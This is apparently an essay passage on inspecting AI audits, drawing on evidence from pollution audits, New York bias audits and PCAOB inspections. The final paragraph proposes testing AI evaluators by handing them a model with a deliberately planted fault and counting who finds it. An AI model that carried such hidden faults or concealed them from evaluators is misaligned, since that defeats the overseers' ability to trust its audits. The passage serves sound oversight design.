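An inspector of AI audits would have very few to examine. The blog post uses 64 inspected audits from each big accounting firm, whereas an AI auditor might complete five in a year. If a fifth of its audits were deficient on average, all five would still be sound about a third of the time (0.8 to the power 5). An inspector couldn't rely on deficiency rates and would have to examine each audit closely. To do this, Brundage and colleagues suggest having another auditor with the same access repeat the audit.

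### When another layer helps

A second check on audits can work if the checker examines the substance of the work. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became more honest after they were randomly assigned and centrally paid, and engineering colleges began repeating some of their readings. In New York, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same bias audits as the city and found far more potential problems.

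PCAOB inspections also seem to have improved audits, at least in their earlier years. In a 2016 study, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let American inspectors in and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result is hard to explain if inspection is only a ceremony.

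In AI, an inspector could repeat some of an evaluator's tests and also interview the developer's staff separately to see whether the evaluator missed something. It could also give evaluators a model with a planted fault, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2025, and count how many find it. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one. But if an evaluator repeatedly missed them, people would have reason to doubt its clean reports.
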